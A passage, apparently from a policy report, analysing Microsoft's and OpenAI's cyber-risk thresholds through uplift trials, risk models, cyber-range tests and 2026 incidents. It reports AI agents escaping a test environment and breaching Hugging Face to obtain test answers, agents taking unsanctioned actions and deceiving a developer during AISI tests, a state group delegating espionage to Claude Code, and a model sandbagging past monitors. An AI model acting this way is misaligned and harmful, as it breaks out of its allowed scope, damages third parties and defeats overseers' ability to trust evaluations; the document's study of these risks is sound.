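The control groups in both trials had no AI but could presumably use other present-day tools. This is close to a 2021 baseline but very different from Microsoft's, since a trial of Microsoft's threshold would give the control group the best open-weight model available. If the DeepSeek model in the penetration-testing trial is free to download, as DeepSeek's best-known models have been, Microsoft would count that trial's whole effect as part of the baseline.

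### Who gains most

The evidence conflicts on whether AI helps novices or experts more. RAND's estimates suggest that novices gain more, though not reliably. EURECOM's *Decompiling the Synergy* (2025) found that novices using AI understood programs as well as experts did when reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. AI was least useful for finding vulnerabilities, because false alarms misled people. That last result is probably out of date, because models have since found many real flaws.

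By contrast, *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that experienced teams gained a lot from AI, while less skilled teams did worse with it. The comparison covered 120 teams that used AI agents and 958 human-only teams in a three-day competition with 36 challenges, run by Hack The Box, a cybersecurity training company. The teams could apparently choose whether to use AI, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

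These results are compatible if beginners gain most from explanations and experts gain most from agents that someone must direct and check. As agents need less direction, the experts' advantage should shrink. RAND's second test suggests it already has for simple targets.

Defenders can gain from AI too. *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and Baruwal Chhetri, 2025) studied 58 people who had to recognise phishing emails or network intrusions. With AI, they raised fewer false alarms about emails and missed fewer intrusions. Fully measuring attackers' uplift would therefore mean testing them against defenders who also have AI. A well-staffed power company might cancel out much of the attackers' gain, but a waterworks with nobody watching its network at night would not.

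### What attacks cost

Price comparisons between AI and human attackers usually use hourly rates. In one study, whose abstract the Social Science Research Council reproduces, an AI agent called ARTEMIS competed with ten professional penetration testers. It found nine valid vulnerabilities and outperformed nine of the testers. Some versions of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional.

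The cost of a successful attack depends on how long it takes as well as the hourly price, so the saving would disappear if the agent took more than 3.3 times as long as the professional to get the same result. The agent also produced more false alarms than the professionals did, and a person has to spend time checking them. But an attacker can run many copies of the agent at once, and hiring as many professionals would be much harder.

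Irregular's *Offense at Scale* explains why reducing the effort an attack takes matters even if the attack is no more likely to succeed. Many organisations rely on what Irregular calls attacker scarcity: so few people can carry out sophisticated attacks that they concentrate on the most valuable targets. A software company with 50 staff is fairly safe because experts pursue more valuable targets, not because it is well defended. The same is probably true of many small waterworks. If AI makes the difficult steps easy, attackers can be less selective.

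Irregular also argues that a model can have this effect without automating a whole attack, because speeding up the bottleneck steps is enough. Its evidence comes from models' results on security tasks, including forging digital signatures, not from measured costs of real attacks. The argument is plausible, but Irregular gives no indication of how far costs have fallen.

An evaluator who measures only an attack's chance of success can also miss the uplift from lower costs. If each attempt costs a tenth as much, a gang with a fixed budget can make ten times as many. The number of victims could then rise tenfold even if each attempt is no more likely to succeed.

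### Replacing a yes-or-no cut-off with probabilities

Even a numerical threshold would leave some uncertainty. Suppose a company defined meaningful uplift as a doubling of the chance of success, and a trial estimated a 1.9-fold increase, with a plausible range from 0.9 to 4. The model would fall below the threshold if the company considered only the 1.9 estimate, but there would still be a substantial chance that the true figure was above two.

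This is one reason Jackson and colleagues object to yes-or-no cut-offs. They also think companies focus too much on dramatic new abilities, such as taking over a fully patched network, and may miss gradual improvements in ordinary attacks. A company still needs some cut-off to decide whether to release a model, but it could apply that cut-off to the estimated probability of serious harm instead of a single test result.

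The Bayesian network they propose, in which linked causes each have a probability, would combine tests, attack records and expert opinion. The basic calculation is simple. Suppose analysts think there is a 20% chance that a model gives novices meaningful help. They run a trial that detects real help 80% of the time and raises a false alarm 10% of the time. If the trial finds an effect, the probability becomes:

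(0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 67%

If the trial finds no real help, the probability of such help falls from 20% to 5%. But if the trial is so small that it detects real help only 30% of the time, a negative result lowers the probability only to 16%. A company that treated such a result as proof of safety would be seriously mistaken, and a network would make the mistake easier to see.

The Berkeley paper's phishing case breaks the problem into how realistic the messages are, how well attackers choose their targets, how much they automate, and how many attacks there are. The paper uses records of more than 1.1 million phishing attacks in one quarter of 2025. Destructive attacks on power or water plants are rare, and nobody has comparable records of them.

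Jackson and colleagues acknowledge several problems with their method. Industry reports may exaggerate a threat to sell products, experts often disagree, and someone has to keep revising the network as attackers change.

### Risk models built on the stages of an attack

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, have gone further towards actual estimates. They modelled nine kinds of attack, including sabotage of infrastructure, and calculated the expected damage per year:

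attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

An attack's chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage, such as getting in and moving through the network, so small improvements at each stage multiply. If an attack has eight stages and each works half the time, the attack succeeds 0.4% of the time. Raising each stage to 60% raises the total to 1.7%, more than four times as much. An evaluator who tested one stage would see only a 1.2-fold improvement and might not call it meaningful.

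They call the ratio of the chances of success "efficacy uplift" and the ratio of the total numbers of attempts "volume uplift". The novices in the first table have an efficacy uplift of 10 and a volume uplift of 1, because the number of attempts does not change. A third kind, "target uplift", means an attacker can take on larger or better-defended victims. It has no simple formula.

To estimate the effect of AI, the researchers asked experts how each factor would change if a model could solve particular tasks from two hacking benchmarks. They then sampled repeatedly from the experts' ranges to produce a spread of possible results. Expected damage rose in seven of the nine scenarios with the models of autumn 2025, and rose further if a model could solve every task in both benchmarks. No single factor explained most of the increase, and neither weak nor strong attackers consistently gained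 more.

In the two scenarios that cover infrastructure, attackers at the fourth level of RAND's five-level scale (leading state institutions) move from IT systems to operational technology to sabotage a facility. The estimates suggested that the models of 2025 could not help much with the sophisticated exploits needed at a large facility, but that a model able to solve every task probably could. With such a model, more groups would attack large facilities, although successful attacks would increase more at small ones. Models have built zero-day chains in 2026, so the case of the more capable model is probably closer to the present.

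The infrastructure estimates have the weakest inputs. Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms. The researchers approached 43 experts, and nine took part. For the other eight scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated five experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

In the ransomware scenario, where both groups made estimates, the imaginary and human experts gave similar chances of success. But the imaginary experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower, and the human experts' estimates of the increase in total damage were sometimes more than ten times as large as theirs. If the same bias affects the infrastructure scenarios, the estimates for those scenarios could be much too low.

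The simulated experts may also have produced some of the odder results, such as AI appearing to reduce the damage from state espionage and from ransomware attacks on large firms. The researchers think this happened partly because the simulated experts ignored some of the extreme possibilities in the baseline, which lowered the average.

Other inputs are uncertain even when human experts estimate them. Attackers rarely publish their failures, so nobody knows how often each stage of an attack succeeds. The benchmarks do not test every skill an attack needs. The models hold defenses fixed and measure harm only in dollars. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions, and see the figures as a way for experts to find out where they disagree.

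The nine scenarios largely omit the attack that Microsoft describes at its High level. The researchers excluded amateur attacks on critical infrastructure because amateurs generally cannot carry them out. They recognise that if no amateur attempts such an attack today, the baseline is zero, and nobody can calculate a ratio from zero. For these attackers, an evaluator would do better to report the chance of success directly. If three in a hundred novices could stop a simulated waterworks for a week with a model's help, and none could without it, Microsoft would need to judge the 3% figure.

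## Autonomy, hardened targets and the step from High to Critical

Evaluators who measure uplift assume that a person carries out the attack and a model helps. With the strongest models, those roles have partly reversed, and the person may do little more than choose a victim. Liu and colleagues distinguish "uplift" risk, where people and AI work together and attacks become easier, from "autonomy" risk, where the AI runs the attack from reconnaissance to final effect. The two overlap, with several degrees between them.

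| Degree | What the model does | What the person still does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Explains and answers questions | Everything else | Novices in RAND's trial who needed help getting started |
| Toolmaking | Writes the programs | Breaks in and runs them | The ransomware seller of 2025 |
| Supervised action | Works on the victim's systems | Directs the work throughout | The attacker on European banks, who typed about 200 instructions a day |
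| Delegated action | Runs most of the attack | Chooses targets and approves a few major steps | The espionage campaign GTG-1002 |
| Independent action | Runs the whole attack | Sets the goal | Tests on simulated office networks |
| Unrequested action | Attacks something nobody asked it to attack | Nothing | The breach of Hugging Face |

Microsoft's High level can apply to any of the first five degrees, because it depends on what the person can achieve, regardless of how the model helps. OpenAI's Critical level starts at independent action. OpenAI also studies Long-range Autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, such as a whole cyberattack, including deceiving people where the attack requires it. OpenAI has not set High or Critical levels for this ability.

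### GTG-1002

The best-known case of delegated action came to light in November 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes spying by GTG-1002, the company's name for a group it believes was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into several. According to AI News, Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work by itself, at times making several requests a second. People stepped in at only four to six important decision points per campaign.

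The percentage depends heavily on what Anthropic counted. If Claude took 10,000 actions in a campaign and people made six decisions, Claude's share of the actions would be over 99.9%. Its share of the skilled labour could be much lower, because many of its actions were probably trivial and the human decisions included when to start breaking in and which data to take.

Outsiders cannot check the figure because it comes from Anthropic's own records. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* reported that security critics were sceptical. Claude also sometimes reported passwords that did not work, so somebody had to check its results. The tests and attacks of 2026 make the claim more plausible than it was at the time, but they do not confirm the number.

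It is unclear whether the campaign reached any of Microsoft's upper levels. Spying falls outside High, and Critical covers expert, well-resourced attackers only if the model enables "novel and effective strategies against hardened targets". The group's methods were mostly familiar, but the amount of work it handed to the model was new. Microsoft does not say whether that counts as a novel strategy, and no one outside the investigation knows how well the victims had protected themselves.

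### Tests on simulated office networks

A cyber range can test a model without any human help. In The Last Ones, a range from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a model must complete 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of a whole company network. AISI estimates that the attack would take human experts about 20 hours.

With the same computing budget, GPT-4o, from 2024, completed an average of 1.7 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. Raising the budget tenfold improved results by up to 59%, so an attacker could get further by spending more. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, succeeding in three of ten attempts and averaging 22 steps. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that by May the model had finished in six of ten.

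AISI cautiously concluded from the April result that the model could attack at least "small, weakly defended and vulnerable" company systems by itself once it had network access, according to a statement in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*.

The designers of a cyber range usually plant a route for the attacker, so every machine the model meets is likely to be vulnerable. This makes the task easier than a real attack. Liu and colleagues call this a "presumption of guilt", and their own tests mix vulnerable machines with secure ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best model they tested, scored 0.59 out of 1 on single vulnerable machines, 0.37 on groups of machines and 0.13 on linked machines that it had to break into in sequence. No model completed the longest sequence. The models they tested date from 2025, and newer ones have since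 done better.

AISI's latest range, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted attack route. GPT-6.2 Astra completed it in all 12 attempts, which suggests a true success rate above roughly 73% under these conditions. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) adds that the earlier GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 attempts and that an infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol did not succeed in any attempt.

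The conditions favoured the model. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, a setup error gave it a head start, and no security team was watching. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing.

Adding defenders could make a large difference. Suppose each of the 32 steps in The Last Ones carried a 5% chance of setting off an alarm that ended the attack. A model that always completed the attack on an unmonitored network would then succeed on a monitored one only 19% of the time (0.95³²). If the chance of an alarm were 1% per step, it would succeed 72% of the time. Irregular's finding that Astra was much worse at evading detection than at exploiting flaws suggests alarms would matter. But at $50 an attempt, an attacker with a 19% success rate who doesn't care which company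 they breach would need about five attempts, or $250, for each success.

Automatic defences are easier to include in a test than human defenders. Liu and colleagues put vulnerable websites behind firewalls that filter suspicious requests. They wrote that no model got past the firewalls, but their table of scores shows three models each solving one of the three firewall challenges. Either result is weak evidence of how models would fare against people, who can disconnect a machine or call the police.

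### What "hardened" could mean

Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, and EconoTimes both call Zero Energy hardened. Under the definition used here, a hardened system must be patched, well configured and actively defended. Zero Energy does not qualify because nobody was defending it. Microsoft and OpenAI both refer to hardened targets at their Critical levels, and OpenAI refers to "reasonably hardened" targets at its High level. Neither company defines these terms.

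The word could describe at least four things:

- a product whose makers built it to withstand attack, such as a browser with a sandbox;
- a network whose owner installs patches promptly and limits who can do what;
- a network with people who watch for intruders and respond;
- a system that a particular class of attacker has tried and failed to break into.

An organisation can be hardened in one of these senses and exposed in the others. A clerk at a small-town waterworks may use one of the world's best-protected browsers on a network that nobody monitors at night, with a server last patched in 2021. Breaking the browser would show more capability than breaking into the server, but either might give a model access to the pumps.

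The definition of "hardened" can decide a model's rating. One evaluator might accept Zero Energy as hardened because of its security controls, and conclude that GPT-6.2 Astra had met half of OpenAI's second test for Critical, leaving only the question of whether its strategy was new. Another might require active defenders and conclude that no range result counted, a reading that a company has a reason to prefer if it wants to release a model.

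A worse problem with judging hardness after the fact is that whenever a model breaks into a system, a sceptic can always say the system cannot have been hardened. By that reasoning, no model could ever meet the threshold, however many systems it broke into.

A developer could avoid both problems by fixing the standard before the test and defining it in terms of an attacker. For example, a target might count as hardened if a professional with several weeks and $10,000, the resources in RAND's level 2, had tried to break in and failed. A stricter standard could use level 3, which has ten professionals and $1 million. Microsoft already sets its security for model weights by the kind of attacker it has to stop. The single professional's attempt would cost far less than training the model.

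None of this would help much against the attacks now under way. In *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, Martin (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen AI-assisted attacks rise markedly since September. The agency found that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel", and that the victims had often neglected basic precautions. A Critical level that depends on hardened targets covers a different danger, which would also threaten well-defended organisations.

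### Whether Critical is really above High

Two levels are in the right order if any model that meets the higher one also meets the lower one, and if the higher one describes the greater danger.

A model can reach OpenAI's High level by automating whole operations, although High is described as removing bottlenecks and only Critical as acting without human intervention. Critical mainly adds tougher targets, new methods and a wider range of exploits. The distance between the two levels therefore depends partly on how much tougher a "hardened" target is than a "reasonably hardened" one.

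Still, a model that meets the Critical threshold will usually meet the High one too. A model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems by itself has also automated the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws, which meets the High threshold. An exception would be a model that needed $10 million of computing for every attack, which could be Critical without removing any bottleneck to large-scale attacks.

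OpenAI's Critical level may not describe a greater danger than High. The company ranks new kinds of attack highest because they are "unpredictable and scarce", which makes them hard to prepare for. That is a good reason for a well-run power company to fear them. But the criminals who disrupted American pharmacies by attacking Change Healthcare got in with a stolen password. A model that could do the same to hundreds of organisations a week would need no new strategy, so it could stay at High while doing more damage than many Critical models.

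A more basic fault in Microsoft's levels is that Critical can be easier to reach than High. A model can reach Critical by giving a low-skilled person meaningful uplift in finding and exploiting "major vulnerabilities". Microsoft doesn't require any particular harm for this, whereas High requires a highly disruptive or destructive attack. A model that helped a beginner exploit a serious flaw in a shop's systems and just copy its customer list could therefore be Critical without being High.

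Microsoft's levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons suggest what the company may have intended. High includes meaningful help that lets a medium-skilled person develop and deliver a known weapon, and Critical includes help that lets a low-skilled person do the same. The order is clear because the harm stays the same while the required skill falls. At Critical, the model must also "significantly" lower the barriers for the low-skilled person, whereas for cyberattacks Microsoft uses "meaningful uplift" at both levels.

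On the most charitable reading, the harm carries over in the same way. Microsoft says its levels rate the risk to national security or public safety, so "major vulnerabilities" could mean flaws that threaten either one if exploited. A flaw in remote-access software that hundreds of water companies use would qualify, but one in the shop's website would not. High would then cover models that still need a user with some skill, and Critical would cover models that let a beginner find such a flaw and exploit it.

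Three imaginary models show how much the reading matters. In each case, assume that no freely available model can do the same.

- **Model A** coaches beginners through break-ins at small shops, using serious but well-known flaws. They steal customer records.
- **Model B** takes a list of hospitals with ordinary security, breaks in through known flaws and locks their computers, all without further help. It fails against well-defended networks.
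- **Model C** finds unknown flaws in many hardened systems, including power-grid software, and builds exploits of every severity for them by itself. Only an expert can set it up and turn the exploits into a blackout.

| | Microsoft, as written | Microsoft, charitable reading | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | Critical, but not High | Between Medium and High | Below High, unless it helps so many beginners that it removes a bottleneck |
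| Model B | Critical, and also High | Critical, and also High | High |
| Model C | Critical, but not High | Critical, but not High | Critical |

As written, Microsoft's levels put all three models at the top, so a model that can steal shop records would get the same rating as one that can cause a blackout. The charitable reading corrects Model A's rating but leaves few cases that would be rated High. Model B would drop to High only if it needed a moderately skilled person to keep correcting it. OpenAI's levels separate the three models, but they rank the one that locks up hospital systems below the one that needs an expert.

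Microsoft's wording matters less in practice than it appears to from the table, because High and Critical both lead to further review and safeguards before release. The main difference is how tightly the company must guard the model's weights. Microsoft could fix the order of the two levels with one sentence saying that a model is Critical if it enables a low-skilled person to carry out the kind of attack described at High.

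### The Hugging Face incident

Models A, B and C all act only when somebody asks them to, but in July 2026 agents attacked a real company without being asked. OpenAI was using the ExploitGym test to measure how well several of its models could exploit flaws, and had reduced their refusals to measure their full ability. OpenAI (2026) reports that the models escaped from the test environment, reached the internet and inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test. They then broke into Hugging Face's production systems to get the answers. OpenAI says they were "hyperfocused" on solving the test and went to extreme lengths for a narrow goal.

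Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, investigated with OpenAI's cooperation and found that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, at most a few per cent of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched. *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face* (Underhill, 2026) reports that a research model OpenAI never intended to release accounted for most of the activity. GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, also took part.

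Hugging Face detected the intrusion before it knew the source. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the intruders reached some internal datasets and several credentials that its services use. The company found no sign of tampering with its public models. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement, and OpenAI identified itself as the source five days after the disclosure. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, says in The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* that he strongly believes OpenAI had no malicious intent.

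Unlike the office-network ranges, the incident involved a target with defenders. Hugging Face's security team, with AI tools of its own, detected and stopped the agents, but only after they had reached internal data. If its servers count as hardened, the agents arguably did what OpenAI's second test for Critical describes, since they found a new route through real systems with only a general goal. OpenAI first rated a model Critical about six weeks after the disclosure, but that model, Astra, had no part in the incident.

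A second case followed within weeks at AISI, which was testing seven models on two cyber ranges with open internet access and some safety filters off. AISI's *Incident Report* says that agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* counts 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs (about 8%). In one, Mythos 5 tried to deceive a real software developer.

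Most cases of this kind have involved less skill. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests that summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. An agent can do harm this way with abilities well below the Critical level.

### Whether an uplift threshold covers unrequested attacks

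Microsoft's High level requires an actor whom the model helps, and there was no such actor in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's researchers wanted the agents to solve exercises, and the break-in spoiled the measurement. The attack would fall outside High even if somebody had ordered it, because it involved stolen data but no reported interruption of a service.

The threshold probably doesn't need to mention unrequested attacks for evaluators to detect the ability to carry them out. A model that can break into a company without a request can presumably do so on request, so a test of how much it helps people should reveal that ability anyway. However, such a test does not measure how often a model attacks when nobody wants it to, and two models with the same skill can differ greatly in this respect.

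After the incident, OpenAI tried to measure the difference by placing decoy targets around very hard tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol went after the decoys in 56% of tests, while Astra, the more capable model, never did. But in September, AISI reported that, in simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on the software supply chain (attacks through software that other people rely on, as in NotPetya) more often than earlier OpenAI models. The tests set different temptations, so both results may be correct, but neither can be inferred from a model's cyber rating.

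Refusing harmful requests and banning accounts can stop a malicious user, but these safeguards do little when no malicious user is involved. Microsoft requires its further review of a High model before release, but that could be too late to prevent an incident during internal testing, which is when the agents reached Hugging Face.

Microsoft's other categories do not yet fill the gap. Microsoft defines its levels for advanced autonomy by how long and difficult a task the model can complete, without reference to attacks. Its new category for loss of control is closer, but it covers models that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down "when deployed", and Microsoft has not written any levels for it.

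OpenAI had foreseen the danger more clearly. Its framework warns that a High model might get around the company's own controls, and it calls for safeguards against misbehaving models before large-scale internal use. However, the warning accompanies the High threshold and is not one of its criteria. Since the incident, OpenAI has said it needs an approach that goes beyond the current framework, and its assessment of Astra treated malicious users and the model's own unauthorised actions as separate routes to harm.

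California's law has the reverse problem. It leaves out attacks that a person oversees, so it probably doesn't cover attacks by the novices in Microsoft's High level, though it could cover those by agents like the ones at Hugging Face if they did enough damage. Microsoft could cover both cases by keeping its cyber threshold for attacks that people request and writing its loss-of-control levels for attacks that they don't. The loss-of-control levels could specify how often a model may target systems outside its task in tests where doing so would help it succeed.

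## How a company decides that a threshold is crossed, and what follows

Microsoft assesses a model in stages, and only models that look powerful in the first stage go on to the rest. Before any testing, Microsoft draws up risk models for each danger it tracks. For cyberattacks, these describe which attackers and scenarios matter most and which technical steps would slow an attacker down.

In the first stage, Microsoft screens the model for what it calls leading indicators by running it on benchmarks of general ability. These cover six areas, including mathematical reasoning, planning and advanced software engineering, but not hacking. Microsoft thinks general ability currently gives the best early warning, though it intends to move towards direct tests of dangerous skills. It uses only benchmarks on which the best models typically score below 70%, because a test that every strong model passes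 cannot show which is stronger.

Staff repeat the screening at several points in training, again before release, and then at least every six months. Six months is a long time at the current pace of progress, since Mythos Preview went from failing the UK's test on a simulated industrial plant to completing it in about a month.

A model that shows frontier-level ability gets a deeper assessment, in which evaluators test directly for the dangerous skills. They try to draw out everything the model can do, a process called elicitation. They may retrain the model on the skill being tested, improve its instructions, connect it to tools or run several copies as a team. Microsoft tells evaluators to extrapolate their results to the resources of the attackers in its risk models. For the High level, that should mean the resources available to a person of modest skill.

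Evaluators must record their assumptions and any doubts about their methods. Microsoft brings in outside testers when internal experts who are independent of the team that built the model judge that the risk warrants them.

The results lead to a pre-mitigation rating of Low, Medium, High or Critical, which is supposed to describe the model without its safeguards. Microsoft's text is not quite consistent on this, because the deeper assessment includes a "holistic" part in which evaluators may consider possible safeguards in the finished product and how well society could cope with an attack. If those considerations lower the rating, it is no longer strictly pre-mitigation.

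A High or Critical model then gets safeguards, such as training it to refuse harmful requests, monitoring for abuse, or releasing it first to trusted users. Evaluators rate it again, and the new rating has to be Low or Medium. A model trained to refuse still has the ability to build exploits, and a thief who copied its weights could probably remove the refusals. Microsoft partly addresses this by basing its protection of the weights on the first rating. At High, it encrypts them and limits who can access them. At Critical, it expects to add tamper-resistant workstations and physical limits on how fast data can leave the network, but it says security for such models needs further work.

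Finally, the executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, decide whether to release the model. The recommendation they receive includes arguments that the safeguards have reduced the risk to Low or Medium, that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that customers can use the model securely. Microsoft promises that if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce, it will pause development and deployment until it can.

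### Microsoft's ratings of its own models

Microsoft says it will publish each model's risk classification, but its model cards do not always include one. In July 2026 it released a small model specialised in finding and fixing software flaws. The *MAI-Cyber-1-Flash Model Card* (2026) describes extensive testing but gives no rating from Low to Critical, and does not say whether the model fell within the framework. Microsoft AI's *MAI-thinking-1 model card*, for a general reasoning model, has no rating either and refers readers to a technical paper for the safety evaluations. Microsoft may have published the ratings elsewhere.

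Microsoft's testers went beyond the general benchmarks for the cyber model, measuring how well it generated malware, found vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure, developed complete exploits and carried out long tasks. They also tried to get around its safeguards in more than a million multi-turn conversations. An independent assessor reported "no critical-severity findings", but that phrase normally describes how serious a tester's findings are, so it does not mean that the model is below Microsoft's Critical level.

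The model scored zero in all three parts of ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working exploits. Microsoft ran the public benchmarks on the release version, which it had trained not to carry out offensive tasks, so a zero could mean that the model was unable to build the exploits or that it declined to. The scores alone therefore don't establish that the model is well below High. Testers also tried to draw out its abilities by hand, but Microsoft does not give those results in the card.

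Its successor, MAI Cyber 2 Flash, came out in November. According to Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026), it outperforms GPT-6 Astra on CyberGymE2E, a benchmark of finding real vulnerabilities, at less than 2% of the cost per task. TrustList's *MAI Cyber 2 Flash* (2026) gives Microsoft's scores as 92.3% for the model and 91.5% for a larger rival running on half its reasoning budget. Microsoft left out 92 of the 905 tasks because they overlapped with the model's training data. It plans to offer the model only inside its own security products.

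A model that matches Astra at finding flaws is not necessarily as dangerous, since it may be poor at exploiting them. Still, the result shows why screening on general reasoning is risky. A cheap specialized model could do badly at spatial understanding and still be among the best in the world at the skill that matters for this threshold.

### Showing a capability and failing to rule it out

An evaluator can conclude that a model has a dangerous ability, that it lacks the ability, or that the tests are inconclusive. One working exploit chain is enough to show that the model has the ability. Showing that it lacks the ability is much harder, because a model may fail for reasons unrelated to skill, such as poor instructions, too little time or a refusal. OpenAI therefore treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do.

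The way a company scores refusals can determine whether a model reaches a warning level. Astra scored 63% on one of OpenAI's biology tests, below the 80% that the company treats as a warning sign. Many of its wrong answers were refusals, and when OpenAI counted every refusal as a success, the score rose to 90%. The score Astra would get if it didn't refuse lies somewhere between the two. A company that wants to rule out an ability should use the higher score or test a version of the model that doesn't refuse.

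A model could also hide an ability deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra can underperform in tests without the company's monitors noticing, in settings designed to push the model to evade them. This barely affects Astra's cyber rating, because OpenAI already put it at the highest level. It will matter more when a later model does badly on a test and the company has to decide whether to believe the result.

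How much doubt should count depends on the cost of each mistake. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model without safeguards would do 20 times as much harm as putting unnecessary safeguards on a harmless one. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, the company should add the safeguards whenever

p × 20 > (1 − p) × 1

which means whenever p is above 1/21, or about 5%. A company can therefore be right to treat a model as High while believing that it probably isn't. The phrase "cannot rule out" does not reveal where in that range the company's own estimate lies, and 6% and 90% would both fit.

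OpenAI used this kind of precaution in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity. It applied the same safeguards as if it had confirmed that the model reached the threshold. The difference between "High" and "treated as High" hardly matters to customers, but it matters to anyone using the ratings to track how fast models are improving, because a rating may rise when the company becomes less certain, even if the model is no more capable.

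### How Astra became OpenAI's first Critical model

At OpenAI, staff first run automated tests. Each test has a score, set in advance, that suggests a model may have reached a threshold. Staff compile the results into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of senior staff, which can accept the finding, reject it or ask for deeper investigation. The group uses its judgement about all the evidence, including the scores, and makes recommendations to OpenAI's leadership, which makes the final decision. A board committee oversees the process.

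| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's position | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | "Cannot rule out" Critical | Paused work on Astra that did not meet new security rules |
| 18 August | Astra "may meet" Critical | Disclosed a two-week pause in some training; kept its largest planned run on hold |
| 28 August | No change announced | Restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra |
| 1 September | Astra is Critical | Declared its safeguards sufficient for release |
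| 3 September | Astra is Critical | Released GPT-6 Astra, with limited access to its advanced cyber abilities |

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes tests over "the past few days" that led the company to its initial "cannot rule out" conclusion the night before publication. At that point, OpenAI had preliminary results and expert opinions. It ran further evaluations over the next three and a half weeks, and on 1 September it replaced the initial conclusion with a firm finding.

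### Whether two products are "many" critical systems

OpenAI does not say which of the two routes Astra took to Critical. Its plain-language summary follows the first, in which a model finds and exploits unknown flaws in "many" hardened critical systems by itself. The main evidence is that Astra broke into one hardened browser and one hardened operating system with almost no human direction.

The threshold concerns what the model can do, which evaluators have to infer from a sample. Astra succeeded against both targets, and although two is not many, the result may indicate that it could succeed against many more. If OpenAI had picked the two at random from all comparable products, the result would be consistent with a true success rate as low as 22% (at that rate, both attempts would succeed about 5% of the time, because 0.22² is about 0.05). If a hundred such products existed, 22% of them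 would still be many. The argument is weaker because OpenAI chose the products itself, and outsiders can't judge how typical they are without knowing their names.

Irregular's testers also saw Astra find zero-days in other kinds of product. They gave it ten long attack exercises, and it solved nine at least once. Its average success rate was 59%, which was 32 percentage points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's. On a set of programs that the model had to understand without their source code, Astra solved 99.2% within four attempts, compared with 68.7% for its predecessor. This matters because attackers on industrial equipment often have to work without source code, which OpenAI had supplied in both of its own assessments.

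However, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI also gives no breakdown by severity, so readers can't check whether Astra's exploits covered "all severity levels", as the threshold requires. It is also doubtful that a browser is a "critical system", although hospitals and power companies depend on browsers. OpenAI publishes the warning score next to each result for its biology tests, but it describes no such scores in its account of the cyber tests, so outsiders can't tell how far Astra scored above or below OpenAI's own cutoff.

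The published evidence makes it very likely that Astra is much more dangerous than any earlier OpenAI model, but does not quite prove that it meets the threshold as the framework words it. OpenAI was probably still right to apply the label, because putting some customers through unnecessary checks is less harmful than releasing, with weaker protection, a model that can break into major software. OpenAI could have said openly that it was generalising from a few cases, which would have set a clearer precedent for the next model.

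### Whether OpenAI halted development

Under OpenAI's framework, if a model reaches Critical in cybersecurity, the company must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI's announcements don't mention any requirement this strict. In the framework, OpenAI also wrote that it expected to update the document before any model reached that level. It had announced a rewrite but not finished it when it rated Astra.

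OpenAI presents its response as compliance. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company planned to slow development of Astra until it had the right safeguards, "as required by" the framework. But Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the framework as a commitment to pause model development once a model reached the threshold. By that description, OpenAI did less than it had promised, because it planned only to slow development.

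What it stopped was considerable:

- For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) on its latest models intended for release.
- It held back its largest planned run of this kind for longer.
- On 18 August, a "significant number" of other workloads were still waiting to move to more secure systems.

But OpenAI reported that some training and testing of Astra already met the new rules and was going ahead. Smaller-scale work also continued, partly to check the safeguards. OpenAI later said that the two-week pause came after the Hugging Face incident and was for securing the training systems. It gave no dates for the pause, so outsiders can't tell how much of it, if any, came after 7 August, when the company first thought Astra might be Critical.

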